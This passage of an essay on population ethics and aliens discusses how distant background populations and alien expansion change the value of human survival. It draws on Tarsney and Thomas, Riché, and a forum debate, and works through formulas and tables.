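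Human ideas of rationality may not apply to minds with a different evolutionary history. Some advanced civilisations might also have no interest in influencing others. They might stay hidden for safety, avoid interfering on principle, or lie dormant for billions of years until the universe cools and computation becomes more efficient. If only a small share of advanced civilisations belong to the host, it is less clear why its preferences should bind everyone else.

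Norms persist because several agents expect each other to comply, so a rule that a dominant civilisation could impose with almost no effort would be an order rather than a norm. We might have a prudential reason to obey it, but the moral reasons for deferring to a community would be much weaker in that case. Long delays in communication also make norms harder to sustain, because civilisations could not easily verify that others had kept their commitments.

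The most immediate difficulty is finding out what the norms are. Bostrom accepts that, without direct contact, our own moral reasoning may be our only evidence of what the host thinks. He suggests imagining how a disinterested observer, or one with different evolutionary origins, would see a dispute. This can expose human bias, but it gives no independent evidence of what superintelligences prefer. He therefore recommends humility, which is sensible but leaves most practical choices open.

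### Average welfare and distant populations

Average utilitarianism ranks worlds by the average welfare of the beings in them, while total utilitarianism ranks them by the sum. The two usually disagree about whether a huge future population matters more than a small one that is better off. Tarsney and Thomas (2024) show in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* that much of this disagreement disappears if there is a large background population, meaning beings whose existence and welfare our choices do not affect.

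If N background beings have an average welfare of a, and we add n people with an average welfare of w, the overall average changes by

n(w − a)/(N + n)

When N is far larger than n, the denominator is almost the same for every option, so the ranking depends on n(w − a). This is the ranking given by critical-level utilitarianism, which adds up how far each life's welfare is above or below a fixed level, here the background average a. Doubling the number of people doubles the value, as it does under total utilitarianism, but only welfare above a counts in their favour. If a is zero, the ranking is the same as under total utilitarianism.

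A made-up choice shows how large the background must be. Ten billion people are alive, each with a welfare of 2, which is also the background average. We can either raise each person's welfare by 1 or add 1 in 10,000 to the probability that another 10^16 people will live at a welfare of 5. Under critical-level utilitarianism with a level of 2, the second option is 300 times as valuable. The table gives the expected increase in average welfare from each option.

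| Background population | Helping people now | Making the large future more likely |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.0003 |
| 10^11 | 0.09 | 0.0003 |
| 3.3 × 10^13 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |
| 10^16 | 0.000001 | 0.00015 |

An average utilitarian switches to the second option once the background exceeds about 33 trillion. In such cases, the threshold is roughly the size of the large future population divided by the factor by which critical-level utilitarianism favours it. The background can therefore be much smaller than the future population when the factor is large, but it would have to be about as large if the factor were only 2.

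The humans who lived before us, probably somewhat more than 100 billion, are too few for the convergence to matter in practice. If other civilisations have 10^11 members each over their history, 330 of them would be enough. A universe of 150,000 Hubble volumes would need about 0.002 civilisations per Hubble volume to contain that many, while one of 10^203 would need only about 3 × 10^−201. A single civilisation with 10^16 members would also be enough. If animal welfare counts, there may have been enough past animals even without aliens. Tarsney and Thomas argue that real background populations may be large enough.

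Once the background population is large enough, its average welfare matters more than its size. If distant beings had an average welfare of 6, adding 10^16 people at a welfare of 5 would lower the overall average, and an average utilitarian would have a reason to prevent that future. The density λ gives no information about the distant beings' average welfare.

In Tremlett's *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), a written debate on the EA Forum, the researcher Michael St Jules objects that if average welfare is negative, average utilitarianism would favour adding bad lives, as long as they were even slightly less bad than the average.

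*Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* also notes that critical levels above zero have their own drawbacks. With a level of 2, adding 6,000 people at a welfare of 1 reduces the total by 6,000, while adding 100 people at −50 reduces it by only 5,200. The first addition therefore counts as worse, although everyone in it has a life worth living. Some other theories converge on different rankings. Various egalitarian theories, for example, converge on prioritarianism, which adds up welfare but gives more weight to gains for the worse off.

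### Taking space that aliens would have used

Expanding civilisations affect the value of human survival more directly. If aliens would eventually settle a region anyway, human expansion changes who uses it, not whether anyone does. A simple formula for the expected value of human expansion is

sp(v − qa)

- s is the volume of space that a civilisation from Earth would settle.
- p is the probability that it survives long enough to do so.
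- v is the value of each unit of volume in its hands.
- a is the value of each unit in the hands of aliens.
- q is the fraction of s that aliens would otherwise have taken.

The simulation that gave a chance of 3.9 × 10^−17 per planet also gives an estimate of q under SIA. On average, probes from Earth would arrive first in about 5 per cent of the space they could reach, and aliens would otherwise have taken 64 per cent of that 5 per cent, so q is 0.64. A rounder version of the result is about 70 per cent, and other assumptions about when planets and civilisations form give values from roughly 50 to 80 per cent.

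Increasing the chance of survival is worth s(v − qa) per unit of p. The table compares this with its value if we gave no weight to what aliens would have done.

| Value of alien futures compared with ours | q = 0.5 | q = 0.64 | q = 0.7 | q = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 36% | 30% | 20% |
| Half | 75% | 68% | 65% | 60% |
| As bad as ours is good | 150% | 164% | 170% | 180% |

Improving how humanity uses its space raises v, and each unit of v is worth sp regardless of q. The formula therefore favours working more on improving the future and less on ensuring our survival if alien futures are good, and the reverse if they are bad. Someone who expects human expansion to be bad could still favour it if alien expansion would be more than about 1.6 (1/0.64) times as bad.

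The density affects both s and q. The table below shows the results for the earlier model, in which all expanding civilisations set out at the same time and divide the affectable universe equally. The last three columns give the value of human survival as a percentage of its value if we had the whole region to ourselves and nobody else wanted it.

| Expanding civilisations per Hubble volume | Our share of the space | q | Alien futures equal | Half as good | As bad as ours is good |
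|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^−200 | 100% | 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 99% | 0.007 | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| 1 | 52% | 0.57 | 22% | 37% | 81% |
| 100 | 0.7% | 1 | 0% | 0.3% | 1.3% |

If there are 130 expanding civilisations per Hubble volume, Olson's median for fast expansion, our share would be about 0.5 per cent. The simulation gives the same share at its own median. Its average share is higher, at 5 per cent, because less crowded worlds remain possible and we would have much more space in them. Under SSA, the Center on Long-Term Risk found about an 85 per cent chance that there are no expanding civilisations in our future light cone, so q could be at most about 0.15.

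The formula assumes that whoever arrives first keeps the space and that neighbours leave each other alone. But neighbours might fight, which could waste resources or cause suffering. They might also trade. For example, if a neighbouring civilisation experimented on conscious minds, we could offer it resources in exchange for using something like anaesthetics.

### Whether alien futures would be as good as ours

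The displacement argument now depends entirely on how a compares with v. Riché (2025), in *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*, proposes that the two may be similar in expectation. His Civ-Saturation Hypothesis is that we should make decisions on the assumption that expanding civilisations will claim most resources whether or not humanity expands. His Civ-Similarity Hypothesis is that our civilisation would produce about as much value per unit of resources as the others. Together they imply that whether humanity expands matters much less than how well it does so.

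Riché starts from the principle of mediocrity, under which we treat humanity as typical until we have evidence otherwise. In a later post, *The convergent path to the stars*, he argues that such evidence is hard to find. We know little about how a species' characteristics would affect the far future, so humans would have to be strongly abnormal for us to predict a significantly different result. He adds that evolution, competition and the demands of space travel may allow only certain kinds of species to expand, which would make the species that do expand more alike.

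The evidence on whether humans are unusually compassionate is mixed. Riché quotes writers who think they may be, since humans have extended moral concern from their tribe to other people and partly to animals. Others point to factory farming, genocide and humans' unusual degree of planned aggression compared with other primates. If civilisations don't converge on an objective moral truth, we should also expect to prefer a future shaped by human values simply because we share more of them. Riché accepts that his hypothesis fails for someone who cares only about their own precise values and expects humanity to realise them.

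He also quotes Ord's view that we are more likely to be alone in the affectable universe. If we are alone, the Civ-Saturation Hypothesis is false, and it does not matter how good alien futures would be.

In the debate that Tremlett hosted, the AI researcher Tyler John objected that the Civ-Similarity Hypothesis "seems implausible". He argued that he has some control over what humans do in the future but none over what aliens do, and that the best futures are far better than middling ones. Riché replied that his hypothesis concerns the expected value of each civilisation, not how much anyone can change it. John said he had understood this and maintained his objection.

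Our control over the human future is a good reason to work on raising v, as Riché also recommends. But aliens can steer their own futures too, so this control is evidence that v is higher than a only if we expect human efforts to succeed more than theirs, or if we judge success by values they don't share. John also asked whether releasing an AI with the wrong goals would be much the same as letting aliens take over. Riché thinks releasing the AI would be much worse, because some alien civilisations would manage to give their AIs good values.

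In the same debate, the philosopher Will MacAskill separately objected that if people could raise the value of our future from V to V+ or lower it to V−, it seems arbitrary to assign aliens V rather than V+ or V−. He proposed asking instead how our prospects compare with those of a civilisation drawn at random, and thought we could reasonably conclude that ours were quite a bit better or worse. Riché replied that this matters little if our actions change the expected value by less than about 1 per cent. He allowed that the difference could be large for people with much more influence, such as those who choose the values of the first superintelligence.

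Both agreed that alien expansion would reduce the value of preventing extinction by at most a factor of about ten. Riché estimated a likely reduction of up to 75 to 90 per cent, which corresponds to a q of 0.75 to 0.9 if values are equal.

Small differences in value matter more as q rises. If our future is worth 20 per cent more per unit of space than the average alien one, rather than the same, the factor v − qa rises from 0.36 to 0.56 at a q of 0.64, and from 0.05 to 0.25, a fivefold increase, at a q of 0.95. If our future is worth 20 per cent less, the factor is 0.16 at a q of 0.64, but at a q of 0.95 it is −0.15, so human expansion would make the universe worse.
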